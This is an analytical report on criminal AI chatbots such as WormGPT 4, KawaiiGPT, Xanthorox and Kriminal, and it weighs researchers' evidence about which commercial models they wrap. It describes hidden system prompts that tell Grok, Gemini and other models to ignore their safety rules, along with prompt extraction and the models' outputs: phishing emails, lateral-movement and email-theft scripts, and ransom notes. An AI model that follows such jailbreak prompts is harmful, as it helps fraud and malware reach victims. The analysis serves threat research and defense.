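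Crude ransomware often fails because it handles its encryption key badly. SOCRadar's *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected* describes a forum post that claimed to expose the code of a program called NOXIPOM ULTIMATE v4.0. According to the post, the program's makers had heavily disguised the code to make it look complex, but it encrypted files with a very simple method and a password written into the program. Anyone who could read the code could decrypt the files. Unit 42 names the encryption method in WormGPT 4's script but does not explain how the script creates, stores or transmits its key, so readers cannot tell whether the script has the same weakness.

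Finally, the attacker has to collect the money, and a ransom note only makes the opening demand. The attacker also needs a safe way for victims to make contact, someone to negotiate, a way to confirm who has paid, a working decryption program and a way to spend the cryptocurrency without being traced. Groups that threaten to publish stolen data also need somewhere to store it and a site to publish it on.

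How ransomware groups divide their income is a rough guide to which parts of an attack are difficult. Many groups rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and keep most of the ransom. Check Point gives the usual split as 80 percent for the affiliate and 20 percent for the group, and The Gentlemen attracts experienced intruders by offering 90 percent. A group that keeps only a tenth of the income evidently cannot charge much for encryption alone. Competition for affiliates also affects the split, but their large share still suggests that breaking in is harder than supplying the software.

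SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) attributes an AI-driven set of intrusion tools to affiliates of those two groups. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that seven servers the affiliates accidentally left open held stolen credentials, 46 builds of encryption programs and AI chats. The affiliates used AI heavily, but a single chatbot script would not have given them the credentials or the stock of encryption programs.

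Unit 42 describes the WormGPT 4 script as both "functional" and "rudimentary", which is consistent because a very basic program can still do what someone asked for. But the article does not specify whether "functional" means that the researchers ran the script and it encrypted files, or only that the code looked complete. The chatbot also called the script "fully functional" in its reply, but that is not evidence that the script works.

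The test supports the word "rudimentary" better than it supports Unit 42's conclusion that the product lets novices "launch operations previously reserved for knowledgeable hackers". That conclusion goes well beyond the test, which covered only one stage of such an operation and the ransom demand that follows.

The script could still do real harm if, for example, a dismissed employee whose password still worked ran it on an office computer. A small firm without backups might lose years of documents. A customer could also ask the chatbot about each of the other stages, but Unit 42 did not try this with WormGPT 4, so how far a beginner would get is unknown.

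### The undisclosed model

The sellers keep WormGPT 4's underlying model secret, and Unit 42 could not identify it. Unit 42 nevertheless says that versions like WormGPT 4 mark "an evolution from simple jailbroken models" to specialized commercial tools. If WormGPT 4 runs on a jailbroken model, only the way it is packaged and sold has changed. In that case, the technology may even have become simpler since 2023, because the developer of the original WormGPT said he had fine-tuned his model.

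Rapid7, which counts WormGPT 4 among the copycats, is much more skeptical. It calls the modern versions "highly volatile marketing shells" and says they are often basic wrappers around commercial models such as Grok or Mixtral.

This may well be right, but Rapid7 does not demonstrate it for WormGPT 4. It publishes no source code, network traffic or recovered system prompt from the product, and the word "often" allows for exceptions. Simonovich had already identified the same two models, Grok and Mixtral, behind earlier products with the WormGPT name. According to SOCRadar, sellers posted those products on the criminal forum BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025, at least seven months before the WormGPT 4 campaign. If Rapid7 is generalizing from them, its account describes what sellers of this brand have done before, and a wrapper is the natural first guess for WormGPT 4.

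Other clues are ambiguous. The pinned notice about server maintenance suggests that the sellers run a server, but a wrapper also needs one to add the hidden prompt and pass requests along. The villainous tone of the replies could come from a system prompt or from fine-tuning. If buyers do receive the source code, its low price fits a wrapper or a repackaged open-weight model better than an expensive custom model.

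Someone could settle the question by buying and reading that code. A wrapper's code would connect to another company's API, while a self-hosted product's code would load a model from the seller's machines. Unit 42 does not report obtaining the code. Watching a customer's network traffic might not answer the question, because the customer's computer may contact only the seller's server, which can then forward the request to another company. Researchers could still compare the chatbot's answers with those of known models, as Lin and colleagues did for three services.

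The secrecy helps the sellers. If WormGPT 4 is a wrapper, the company that owns the underlying model could cut it off, but an outside researcher would not know which company to warn.

### The leak and the brand in 2026

On February 10, 2026, a BreachForums user claimed to have published the entire user database of a public WormGPT website, including email addresses, payment data and subscription records for more than 19,000 users. The news site Cybernews examined a sample, which reportedly included each customer's plan, currency and amount paid, and looked consistent with real records (Zimmermann, *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*). The operators had not confirmed the leak.

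The website was probably WormGPT 4's, but the evidence is weak. A summary on the Rankiteo blog gives the service's prices as $50 a month and $220 for lifetime access, the same as on Unit 42's list. But a copycat could have taken the prices along with the name, and SOCRadar found two public websites using the brand, neither with a verifiable connection to the original developer.

If the database did belong to WormGPT 4, the service had far more users than the 571 subscribers in Unit 42's screenshot. But some of the 19,000 records may belong to people who never paid, since the site offered a free trial. The payment amounts in the database could show how many people paid, but neither SOCRadar nor Zimmermann gives a total.

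The leak exposed information about users who had been promised secrecy. Zimmermann points out that an email address can lead to a real name or a social media account, and that subscription details would help a blackmailer write a convincing threat. The records could presumably also help the police identify users.

Sales under the WormGPT name continued after the leak. SOCRadar made its purchase by April, and in June Rapid7 published screenshots of a WormGPT website and price list. By August, someone was also using the name to lure people into running malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-13466* (2026), an entry in a public database of software security problems, describes a package named after WormGPT on npm, a library of free code for programmers. Using the package at all, even just to view its help page, starts a hidden program that connects to an attacker's server.

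## KawaiiGPT, free on GitHub

KawaiiGPT is a free chatbot program that anyone can copy from GitHub and run from a command line, where the user types instructions as text. Unit 42 says it was first seen in July 2025, and it had reached version 2.5 when the team wrote about it in November. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month, so the team considers KawaiiGPT's free availability "a threat unto itself".

### Distribution and users

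A screenshot of the GitHub page shows a Python program, a list of the code libraries it needs, a license and an introduction. Unit 42's researchers could often set it up in less than five minutes on most versions of the Linux operating system. They argue that the easy setup makes malicious LLMs available to people who previously lacked the expertise to find, configure and run a custom model.

That is true compared with running a model at home, but not with using WormGPT 4, which has a website with a chat box. Someone who has never used Linux or a command line would probably find the paid product easier. KawaiiGPT's main advantage is that it is free, and it suits people who already know a little about computers.

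The developer posts weekly reports on Telegram. In the one Unit 42 reproduces, the developer claims more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. The Telegram channel had 180 members in early November 2025. Nobody outside the project has checked the developer's numbers. CyberScoop described the registered users as a community of "around 500 developers" who update the tool, but registering only means signing up to use it.

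According to Unit 42, the channel lets members share tips and ask for new features. In one post, the creator shows off KawaiiGPT's response to a request to scan and break into a wireless access point. Unit 42 does not say whether the response would have worked.

### The joking persona

The project's website introduces KawaiiGPT as "Your Sadistic Cyber Pentesting Waifu". *Kawaii* is Japanese for "cute", and a waifu is a fictional character, usually from anime, whom a fan treats as a romantic partner. Pentesting (penetration testing) is attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The chatbot's answers have the same joking tone, often opening with "Owo! okay! here you go..." and a grinning emoji, followed by the phishing email or script.

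Unit 42 interprets the casual language as an attempt to hide malicious intent and warns that it masks the tool's dangerous capabilities. But the persona hides very little, since the website's slogan advertises "Cyber Offense". The word "pentesting" disguises the intent better, because professional testers have legitimate uses for some of the same scripts. CyberScoop reports that sellers of such programs often advertise them as dual-use testing tools.

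The persona shows almost nothing about the technology, because a sentence or two in a system prompt can make most chatbots talk this way. The persona probably works as marketing by giving hobbyists something to joke about and making the tool feel less like a criminal service.

### The phishing email

Unit 42 published four outputs from KawaiiGPT. To get the first, the researchers requested a spear-phishing email from a fake bank. The chatbot instantly wrote a professional-looking message with the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information". The email directs the reader to a fake verification site, where later pages would ask for card details and a date of birth.

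Spear phishing normally means a message tailored to a particular person or organization, but the team describes nothing tailored in this one. It is an ordinary mass phishing email, the kind banks have warned customers about for years. It urgently demands personal details, an approach that also made readers suspicious when Lin and colleagues tested emails from earlier malicious services.

Besides the email, the attacker still needs a believable web address to replace the obvious placeholder link, a working copy of the bank's pages, a list of recipients and a way to get the messages past spam filters. KawaiiGPT might have helped to write the web pages, but the article does not report a request for them.

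### The script for lateral movement

The second request was for a Python script to perform lateral movement on a Linux computer. The resulting script connects to the target over SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a Linux machine over a network and run commands on it. It logs in as a legitimate user and runs any command the attacker supplies.

Unit 42 lists steps an attacker could take next, such as gaining higher privileges, installing a hidden way back in, collecting sensitive files or attacking more machines. The script only carries the attacker's commands to the second computer, so the attacker has to know which commands to send.

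The attacker must also have several things before the script is any use:

- a computer that can reach the target, usually one already compromised on the same network
- the address of a machine that accepts SSH connections
- a username on that machine, with a valid password or digital key

The login details are the hardest of these to get. The script fails without them because it does not guess passwords or exploit a flaw in SSH. An attacker who has them hardly needs the script, because most Linux systems come with an SSH program that can log in with one short command. A script is more useful when an attacker has many machines to try, since companies sometimes use the same password on several.

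Administrators use the ordinary SSH program every day without knowing how the protocol works, so Unit 42 overstates what the script adds when it says the script removes the need for specialized knowledge of SSH protocols. Unit 42 is more convincing when it concedes that the script has no "hugely novel capabilities" and would be most helpful on a poorly protected network.

The test also does not support the concern Andy Piazza raised in the CyberScoop interview, that beginners can get a script by asking in plain words how to find other systems on the network. The researchers used the technical term in their request, and the script they received logs in to a machine whose address the attacker already knows. A request in a beginner's words would have tested Piazza's point better.

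### The script that steals emails

The third output was a Python script that steals emails from a Windows computer. It searches folders for EML files, a common format for storing a single email, and sends them as attachments to an address the attacker controls. Stolen correspondence can be useful for business email compromise because it shows who pays whom and how they normally write to each other.

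This script comes late in an attack, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the victim's computer. Windows does not normally include Python, so the attacker may have to supply it. The script also needs a mail server that will accept its messages, which usually requires an account and password.

Even then, the script might find very little. Many people read their mail in a browser, so the messages stay on the provider's servers. The traditional desktop version of Microsoft Outlook keeps a whole mailbox in one file in a different format. The script would work best on a computer where someone had exported individual messages or used a mail program that stores them as EML files.

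Unit 42 considers the script stealthy because it sends the files with a trusted Python library, which supposedly lets it blend in with normal network traffic. But a company's monitoring system generally can't detect which library produced a message. It records an office computer sending many attachments directly to an outside mail server, when employees' mail normally goes through the company's own. Many companies block or investigate such connections, though a small business without monitoring might well miss them.

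The team adds that a novice could easily improve the script with compression, encryption or transfers in small pieces, to get past simple software that looks for sensitive data leaving a network. It also says these changes take a little Python experience, which many novices do not have. Those novices could ask KawaiiGPT to make the changes, but the article does not include a follow-up request, so it is unclear how well the chatbot would revise its own work.

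### The ransom note

The fourth output was a ransom note, which warns that "military-grade encryption" has locked the victim's files and sets a 72-hour deadline. A payment section explains how to buy bitcoin through an online exchange or a bitcoin ATM and tells the victim to send it to a wallet address. These instructions are of some use to a criminal because many victims have never bought cryptocurrency.

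WormGPT 4's ransom note has the same deadline and boast about encryption as KawaiiGPT's. This is weak evidence that the two tools share a model, because such details are common in ransom notes.

Unit 42 describes the note as "the entire extortion workflow" and claims that it lets novices run a complete ransomware operation, leaving them only the break-in. This is a large overstatement, because the article shows no encryption program from KawaiiGPT. An attacker with only these four outputs could threaten a victim but not lock any files.

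Unit 42 also suggests that KawaiiGPT's attack code may be less complex than WormGPT 4's. That may be right, but the published tests are a poor basis for the comparison because WormGPT 4 wrote an encryption program, while KawaiiGPT wrote scripts for logging in and sending email. The article shows results from both tools for only one task, the ransom note.

### The models behind KawaiiGPT

KawaiiGPT's developer claims to have built a custom model and denies that it is a jailbroken version of a public API. Unit 42 did not determine whether this is true, but noted that the claim attracts people who want a genuinely uncensored tool and gives them a sense of community.

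In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho contradicted the developer. They described KawaiiGPT as an API wrapper that relies on commercial models such as Google's Gemini and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.

Ciancaglini and Sancho write only a few sentences about KawaiiGPT and do not explain how they identified the models. Their account is still much more credible than the developer's because several details in Unit 42's article fit it.

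The best clue is the developer's weekly report, which summarizes operating expenses. A developer would have few expenses if he or she only gave away a program and users ran the model on their own computers, whereas the bill for a server or for access to other companies' models grows with use. The same post mentions current developments involving Grok and Claude, the models of xAI and Anthropic. Unit 42 does not explain this remark, but the developer may have been adding the two models or only trying them out, and either would be natural for someone running a wrapper.

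The user statistics also suggest that KawaiiGPT depends on an outside service. To count weekly active users, the developer needs some system that the program contacts when people use it. A program that ran entirely on the user's computer could also contact such a system, so the statistics do not prove that the model runs elsewhere.

The quick setup is also consistent with KawaiiGPT being a wrapper. Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive server hardware. Even much smaller models can be slow to download. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe an experimental ransomware program that downloads its own 11-gigabyte model. Few home connections could download that much in five minutes.

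Unit 42 was well placed to answer the question because its researchers already had KawaiiGPT running on their computers, whereas WormGPT 4's sellers charge for their source code. The researchers could have tried to read KawaiiGPT's code or watched which servers it contacted, although a relay server could have hidden the final destination, as with WormGPT 4. The article doesn't report that they did either.

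SecurityWeek distinguishes legitimate assistants whose guardrails people bypass from "dark LLMs" that never had any, and puts KawaiiGPT in the second group. If KawaiiGPT sends its requests to Gemini, however, it belongs in the first group.

### Open-source wrappers and open-weight models

Software is open source when its author publishes the code under a license that lets others use, change and share it. Unit 42 describes KawaiiGPT's approach as open-source, and ITdaily calls it an open-source variant that people can install locally. Because KawaiiGPT is a wrapper, both descriptions apply only to the small program that passes messages between the user and the model. People who copy that program do not get a copy of Gemini, whose parameters Google keeps private.

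DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 are open-weight models, but few people own a computer that can run the full versions. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, KawaiiGPT reaches them through an API, as it does with Gemini. It does not supply the parameters of either open-weight model.

The differences matter to users and to anyone who wants to stop them:

| | Open-source wrapper | Open-weight model run at home |
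|---|---|---|
| What the user downloads | A small program | The model's parameters, usually several gigabytes or more |
| Where the model runs | On another company's computers | On the user's computer |
| Without an internet connection | It cannot answer | It keeps working |
| Who can see the requests | The company running the model, and anyone who relays them | Normally only the user |
| Who can cut off access | The company running the model | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

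ITdaily's phrase "installed locally" is therefore accurate for the program but misleading about the model. A wrapper sends each request, such as one for a phishing email, to the company that runs the model, which may keep a record of it. If the developer relays the requests through a server, the developer can read them too. The phrase could lead readers to imagine a complete criminal AI on a laptop, beyond anyone's control, and users to assume that their requests never leave the machine.

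### How providers could cut it off

Ciancaglini and Sancho explain how an AI company can stop a different threat, malware that requests new code from a commercial model while the malware is running. Such malware has to include an API key, a code that identifies the account making the request. When the company discovers the abuse, it can cancel the key, which is "effectively a kill switch". Criminals could keep supplying new keys, but the company could then look for suspicious requests.

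The same method might work against KawaiiGPT, though probably less well. If the developer supplies access through a server, they could restore the service for everyone by installing a new key there. They can also publish a corrected version on GitHub. And because KawaiiGPT uses several models, losing one wouldn't necessarily end the service.

Access to the open-weight models is especially hard to cut off. Google controls access to Gemini and can refuse a customer. DeepSeek and Moonshot can do the same on their own systems, but other companies also host their models and sell access. If Moonshot banned the developer, the developer could still buy Kimi-K2 from another host, so each host would have to notice the abuse separately.

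Money may be a greater obstacle for the developer. Replacing accounts takes time and perhaps money, and a free tool has no subscription income to cover the expense. Neither Unit 42 nor Ciancaglini and Sancho mention any provider taking action against KawaiiGPT.

### Unit 42's argument about open-source releases

Unit 42 says KawaiiGPT's existence "proves that open-source availability must be paired with inherent safety mechanisms". It wants developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, to make alignment training and adversarial stress testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) mandatory before public release.

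The argument does not work for KawaiiGPT, which is an open-source wrapper, though it would be reasonable for an open-weight model released without safeguards. A safety filter in KawaiiGPT's own code would achieve little, since anyone could delete it from their copy. Gemini is not an open release, so if it wrote some of the malicious answers, the problem lay in how well its safeguards resisted misuse and how closely Google monitored its API customers.

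KawaiiGPT's use of DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 gives the argument some support. If these models readily answered the researchers' requests, better training before their release might have made KawaiiGPT less useful, at least while it relied on unmodified versions. But Unit 42 does not identify which model produced any of the four outputs. People can also remove built-in safeguards from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, though KawaiiGPT is not an example of this.

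Two of the outputs are hard to prevent through refusals because similar code has legitimate uses. System administrators often need scripts that log in over SSH, and many programs find files and email them. A model that refused every such request would also refuse many people doing their jobs. A model can refuse when the user states a criminal purpose, but the user can leave that out.

KawaiiGPT better supports Unit 42's recommendation on stress testing, because a wrapper that gets criminal material from well-known models shows that their safeguards can fail in ordinary use. This is as true of closed models as of open ones.

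### Rapid7's assessment and the fake downloads of 2026

Rapid7 was much less impressed. In June 2026 it found little evidence that KawaiiGPT had any technical sophistication beyond the basic functions of generative AI, and called the tool's significance "sociological rather than technical". Rapid7 thinks a free tool can make AI-assisted crime look normal, easy and low-risk, and can introduce beginners to phishing, fraud scripts and impersonation.

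The technical half of this judgment fits the published tests, which produced an ordinary email, an ordinary note and two simple scripts. The sociological half is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Rapid7 describes no users, let alone anyone who started with KawaiiGPT and went on to commit a crime, and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues gives reason to doubt that novices learn much from such tools. KawaiiGPT's effect is also likely to be small if it has only a few hundred regular users, especially since Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

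It is unclear what became of the original GitHub page. Rapid7 describes KawaiiGPT in the present tense as "freely accessible or low-cost", which suggests that people could still get it in June 2026, though someone may have begun to charge for it. But Rapid7 does not mention the page or include a screenshot of KawaiiGPT, though it includes screenshots of several other tools. If GitHub did remove the page, people could keep and share their copies, but these would work only while they could reach a model.

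Criminals also used KawaiiGPT's name as bait. In April 2026, Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* described a campaign, active since February, that imitated more than 25 software brands on GitHub. One fake page offered a KawaiiGPT download and another offered WormGPT. Trend Micro classes both as "lesser-known or fictional AI brands" and thinks names like WormGPT exploit people's curiosity about underground AI.

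Whatever the name on the page, the download was a Windows program disguised as a graphics driver updater, and it contained no chatbot. The program first checked for signs that a security researcher was examining it, and it could switch off much of Microsoft's built-in antivirus protection. It then installed two pieces of malware, Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep a person logged in to websites. GhostSocks lets the attackers send internet traffic through the victim's computer, so that it appears to come from the victim.

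The attackers used disposable GitHub accounts. When GitHub removed a page, they opened another account and tried a different name, according to Trend Micro. Trend Micro does not report how many people downloaded the fake KawaiiGPT.

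## Criminal chatbots that run on other companies' models

KawaiiGPT's developer claims to have a custom model but sends users' requests to somebody else's. Researchers have examined several paid chatbots whose sellers did much the same, including two products that used the WormGPT name, a $300-a-month service called Xanthorox and a website called Kriminal. Most of the evidence comes from the chatbots' own answers, which a seller can fake, and from code or hidden instructions that the sellers failed to protect. The evidence on Xanthorox is better because Google investigated and confirmed that the service was using its models.

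### The Grok and Mixtral versions of WormGPT

In June 2025 Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, traced one product named WormGPT to Grok and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. One seller advertised the Mixtral version on BreachForums on October 26, 2024, and another offered the Grok version there on February 25, 2025. Customers used both through Telegram chatbots. The Mixtral version's channel had about 7,500 members.

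The sellers described their products fairly mildly. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, the October advertisement offered a language model focused on "cyber security and hacking issues" and disclaimed legal responsibility for what customers did with it. The Grok version was presented as an "Uncensored Assistant".

It is unclear what either product cost. CyberScoop and The Record both give about €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private setup. But the developer of the original WormGPT charged exactly these prices in 2023, and Simonovich lists them in a passage about that product. The report says only that the seller of the Mixtral version accepted subscriptions and one-time payments, so the two outlets may have mistaken the original WormGPT's prices for those of the later products.

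Simonovich asked both chatbots to write a phishing email and a PowerShell script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer, and both did. The report does not cover whether the scripts worked, but its main purpose was to find out which models had written them.

The model receives the system prompt, which contains the hidden instructions, together with the customer's message, so it can repeat those instructions if a customer finds the right way to ask. Simonovich extracted them with jailbreak techniques, which the sellers also used.

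The Grok version's replies named Grok as its underlying model. Simonovich extracted its system prompt a few days later, and a different one a few days after that, although the seller had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing its instructions. The change of prompt suggests that someone was actively maintaining the product.

The conclusion that this chatbot was a wrapper on Grok is probably right, although Cato published no network traffic or account records to confirm it. A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence by itself, because models learn partly from text that other models wrote and sometimes give the wrong name, and a seller can instruct a chatbot to give any name. But a seller who wants customers to believe in a special hacking model gains nothing by planting the name of a famous commercial one. The system prompt also contained instructions for getting around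 safeguards, which a wrapper needs.

The Mixtral version's system prompt mentioned Mixtral. The chatbot also gave two technical details that match Mixtral's design. Mixtral uses two of its sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text, and it has eight "key-value heads", components that help the model relate words to one another. Simonovich concluded with "high confidence" that the product ran on Mixtral.

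The name in the prompt is the stronger evidence that the chatbot runs on Mixtral, because the seller had no reason to name Mixtral in another model's instructions. The technical details are weaker evidence. A model cannot look up its own settings, so a chatbot with Mixtral's name in its instructions might produce those details from published information about Mixtral. Simonovich also thinks the seller probably fine-tuned the model on illicit data, but the system prompt alone could explain the chatbot's behavior.

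Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognize the hidden instructions in requests to Grok and cancel the seller's API keys. Mistral may be unable to cut off access to Mixtral in this way because it is an open-weight model. The report does not establish whether the seller ran Mixtral on a private machine or rented it from a hosting company.

Neither model company commented. xAI and Mistral did not answer repeated requests from The Record or emails from CyberScoop.

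### Xanthorox, sold as a private, locally hosted model

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo report in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Trend Micro's test of the product, that its creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025. According to an investigative post cited by Ciancaglini and Sancho, he started it after a failed partnership with a group trading on the WormGPT name.

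The service was easy to find. It had a website, documentation on GitHub and video guides on YouTube, and customers could email the creator. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that he first charged $200 a month, sold at least 13 subscriptions and then raised the price to $300. If 13 subscribers each paid $200 for one month, he earned $2,600.

By the time of Trend Micro's test, he also offered an advanced package for $2,500 a year, less than twelve payments of $300. It added fine-tuning for the customer, early access to new features and round-the-clock support. A companion program, Agentex, was advertised as able to turn a written request for malware into a finished program. Sancho and colleagues could not test it, but a demonstration video suggested that it ran on the customer's computer and got its code from the same model as the chatbot.

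#### The claim and the tests

The creator claimed that Xanthorox used custom-built models on its own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He said this protected customers' privacy because no outside company would see what they asked. He also said the product was for security research and ethical hacking, and threatened to ban anyone who used it to build phishing sites.

He had already undermined the claim publicly on his Telegram channel, where, according to Scientific American, he admitted to struggling with limited hardware while using versions of Claude and DeepSeek. He could have run a version of DeepSeek himself, but could only have used Claude through another company's computers.

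Sancho and colleagues found the chatbot good at programming. It wrote a program that loads encrypted code into memory while avoiding some common detection methods, and a script that disguises JavaScript code. The researchers called both results effective and well explained, but they do not describe testing them against security software. They also say ordinary chatbots refuse all such requests, which is doubtful for the JavaScript script because many legitimate companies disguise their code to discourage copying.

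The chatbot was much less useful for research. It had no internet access, and the switch for enabling access produced an error. It could not look up a target or read criminal forums, and it had no information on fairly recent software flaws. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords, although it would write code to sort through data that other malware had stolen. The researchers did not ask for a phishing site because the request could have lost them the account.

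#### The evidence for Gemini

Xanthorox output its system prompt when the researchers asked for it. The prompt told the model to disregard moral limits, gave it a flirtatious female personality and described some tools. The text was probably genuine, because Xanthorox produced the same text on several attempts and sometimes without being asked.

The instructions to disregard limits suggest that the chatbot runs on another company's model, because a seller with a private model could start from an uncensored one and would have little need for a jailbreak.

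When Sancho and colleagues asked about the underlying model, the chatbot's answers repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro and gave a limit of 72,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once. The researchers inferred from this limit that the model was the older Gemini Pro 1.0. That inference is weak, because the number came from the chatbot and a wrapper can set its own limit. The provider matters more than the version, because a service that uses Gemini cannot be locally hosted. Google publishes the parameters of Gemma, a separate family of models, but runs Gemini only on its own computers.

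The researchers also asked the chatbot to summarize its fine-tuning data, and it described material meant to remove its inhibitions. They considered this description confirmed because the chatbot gave similar answers several times. But a model cannot open its training files and may only have been elaborating on its system prompt, so its answers are weak evidence of what the data contained.

#### Google's response

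Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which replied that it had investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox "was accessing our models in clear violation" of Google's rules on prohibited use. This is much stronger evidence than any of the chatbot's answers, because Google can check which accounts sent requests to Gemini.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) states that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini, and was not a custom AI. Its creator had combined these products with open-source software, including the chat programs LibreChat and Open WebUI. Google disabled all the accounts and developer projects it had linked to the service. It did not publish the records behind its findings or name the other commercial models.

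Customers who had paid for privacy were therefore sending at least some of their requests to Google. Sancho and colleagues point out that the creator had good reason to hide this, because admitting that he used a jailbroken Gemini would have drawn Google's attention. They suspect he left out internet access for the same reason, since a chatbot that visited criminal sites would be easier to notice. That is plausible, but a broken feature would explain the error message just as simply.

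Xanthorox may have stayed in business after Google's action. In June 2026 Rapid7 published a screenshot of its price list, and the following month the security company ThreatDown included the service in a survey of criminal AI websites. A working website does not prove that the chatbot still worked, but Xanthorox's creator could have continued without Gemini if the service used several models.

### Kriminal, a subscription website built on Grok

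Kriminal is a chatbot sold through an ordinary website that anyone can find on Google. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, analyzed it in August 2026. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a polished site with a login button, a status page and a cryptocurrency checkout that resembles the one from Stripe, a mainstream payment company. Kriminal's actual payment processor does not check customers' identities.

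The seller promises an AI with "no filters, no guardrails" and claims on a cybercrime network that it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

#### What it sells

Kriminal has four paid plans and a free plan with a limited number of messages. ThreatDown also gives a price of ten cents per message. The table compares that price with the cost per message for a subscriber who uses the whole monthly allowance, and shows how many messages a subscriber has to send before the plan becomes cheaper.

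| Plan | Monthly price | Messages a month (approximate) | Cost per message | Messages needed to match ten cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents | 130 |
| Operative | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents | 350 |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents | 600 |
| Ghost | $99.00 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents | 990 |

A subscriber who uses a plan's full message allowance pays 35 to 50 percent less per message than the advertised ten cents. Light users lose this saving. For example, someone on the Agent plan who sends 50 messages pays about 26 cents for each. Ghost, the most expensive plan, costs slightly more per message than Shadow Dev and includes extra features.

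The seller also claims more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that these are the seller's own figures. Even if they are accurate, they amount to only about eight messages per user, when the cheapest paid plan allows 200 a month. At ten cents each, all the messages would have cost customers $1,840. Most users probably tried the free plan and left.

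Some tasks are priced separately, at 55 to 90 cents for a file of publicly available information about a person or company and 12 cents for tracing a cryptocurrency payment. Kriminal has a mode for writing code that exploits software flaws, and customers can connect it to ordinary programming tools. Ghost adds four personas that specialize in following money, developing attacks, analyzing documents, and impersonating others or inventing identities.

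ThreatDown says Kriminal's own engineers spelled out the criminal purpose of these personas in the code, but that purpose is clearer for some personas than for others. The descriptions mention "offensive code" and "identity construction", but also document analysis and asset tracing, which are routine work for lawyers and fraud investigators. ThreatDown interprets the money persona as a tool for laundering, though its description is less explicit. The feature list in SecureWorld also includes roleplay and a "conspiracy" mode, so some intended users may just want a chatbot that never refuses. The seller's advertising on a cybercrime network is clearer evidence of whom the product is for.

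#### The evidence for Grok

A website usually sends a program to the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. In Kriminal's program, ThreatDown found a list of the outside companies that supply the service, with links to the pages where each company's customers add credit to their accounts. The list was probably part of the operators' control panel, carelessly sent to every visitor.

xAI's Grok is listed as the main engine for all chats and agent tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, is listed for specialized tasks with Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3. The company Tavily supplies web search.

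The chatbot's answers mostly agree with the code. When the researchers asked it to drop the Kriminal persona, it said it was Grok 4 from xAI. It also named Tavily as its search provider and revealed its system prompt, which tells whatever model receives it to ignore its safety rules.

This is strong evidence that the chatbot runs on Grok. A seller can make a chatbot give a false name, but has little reason to fake a list of bills, especially one that contradicts the advertising. ThreatDown could also check the chatbot's answer about one supplier, Tavily, against the code, and the answer was correct.

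The code lists three versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot identified its model as Grok 4. The operators may have changed models without updating the list, or the chatbot may have been wrong about its version. Both pieces of evidence point to xAI, but neither is a record of actual requests, which pass through Kriminal's server.

#### The weaker evidence for Claude

Kriminal sells a second chat option for long documents at 15 cents a message. ThreatDown found code that associates this option with Anthropic's Claude, but the code does not show how Kriminal got access to Claude. The published supplier list has no billing link for Anthropic, and its entry for OpenRouter mentions only the models from Mistral and Meta.

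The operators might have an account they left off the list, buy Claude through an intermediary or use a stolen key. Or they might charge an extra five cents for the Claude name and send the request to a cheaper model. The chatbot did not confirm that it used Claude, so SecureWorld treats this finding as much less certain than the one about Grok. ThreatDown's conclusion is less careful and states as fact that Claude handles the long documents.

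### Why sellers rent a model

A wrapper needs so little capital that it can stay in business with very few customers. Xanthorox's first 13 known subscriptions might have covered a modest API bill, but they could not have paid for developing a competitive model.

Kriminal's prices look like those of a business that pays for every answer. Its operators limit the number of messages, while WormGPT 4's sellers advertise unlimited use. Companies that rent out models usually charge for the amount of text the model receives and produces, and the text it receives includes the seller's system prompt and often the earlier conversation. Kriminal's operators still take some risk, because a long exchange costs them more than a short one while the customer pays the same.

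Sellers who use stolen API keys avoid these costs. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers often take the keys from poorly secured open-source AI tools, some of which still have their default passwords. Nobody has shown that Xanthorox or Kriminal used stolen keys. The billing links in Kriminal's code suggest that its operators pay for at least part of what they use.

Quality is another reason to rent a commercial model. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that none of the uncensored models available for download was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. By July 2026, however, open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). An analyst at the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because running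 an open-weight model takes expertise and computing power.

The operators of a wrapper also don't have to improve the model themselves. When xAI releases a better Grok, they can switch to it by changing a line or two of code, provided their jailbreak still works.

Sancho and colleagues argue that a careful seller has to limit what customers may ask, because the model's owner is more likely to notice a criminal request the more detailed it is. Xanthorox's ban on phishing sites fits this explanation, although the creator may also have wanted legal cover. Kriminal's operators seem less cautious, since they offer both web search and unrestricted code.

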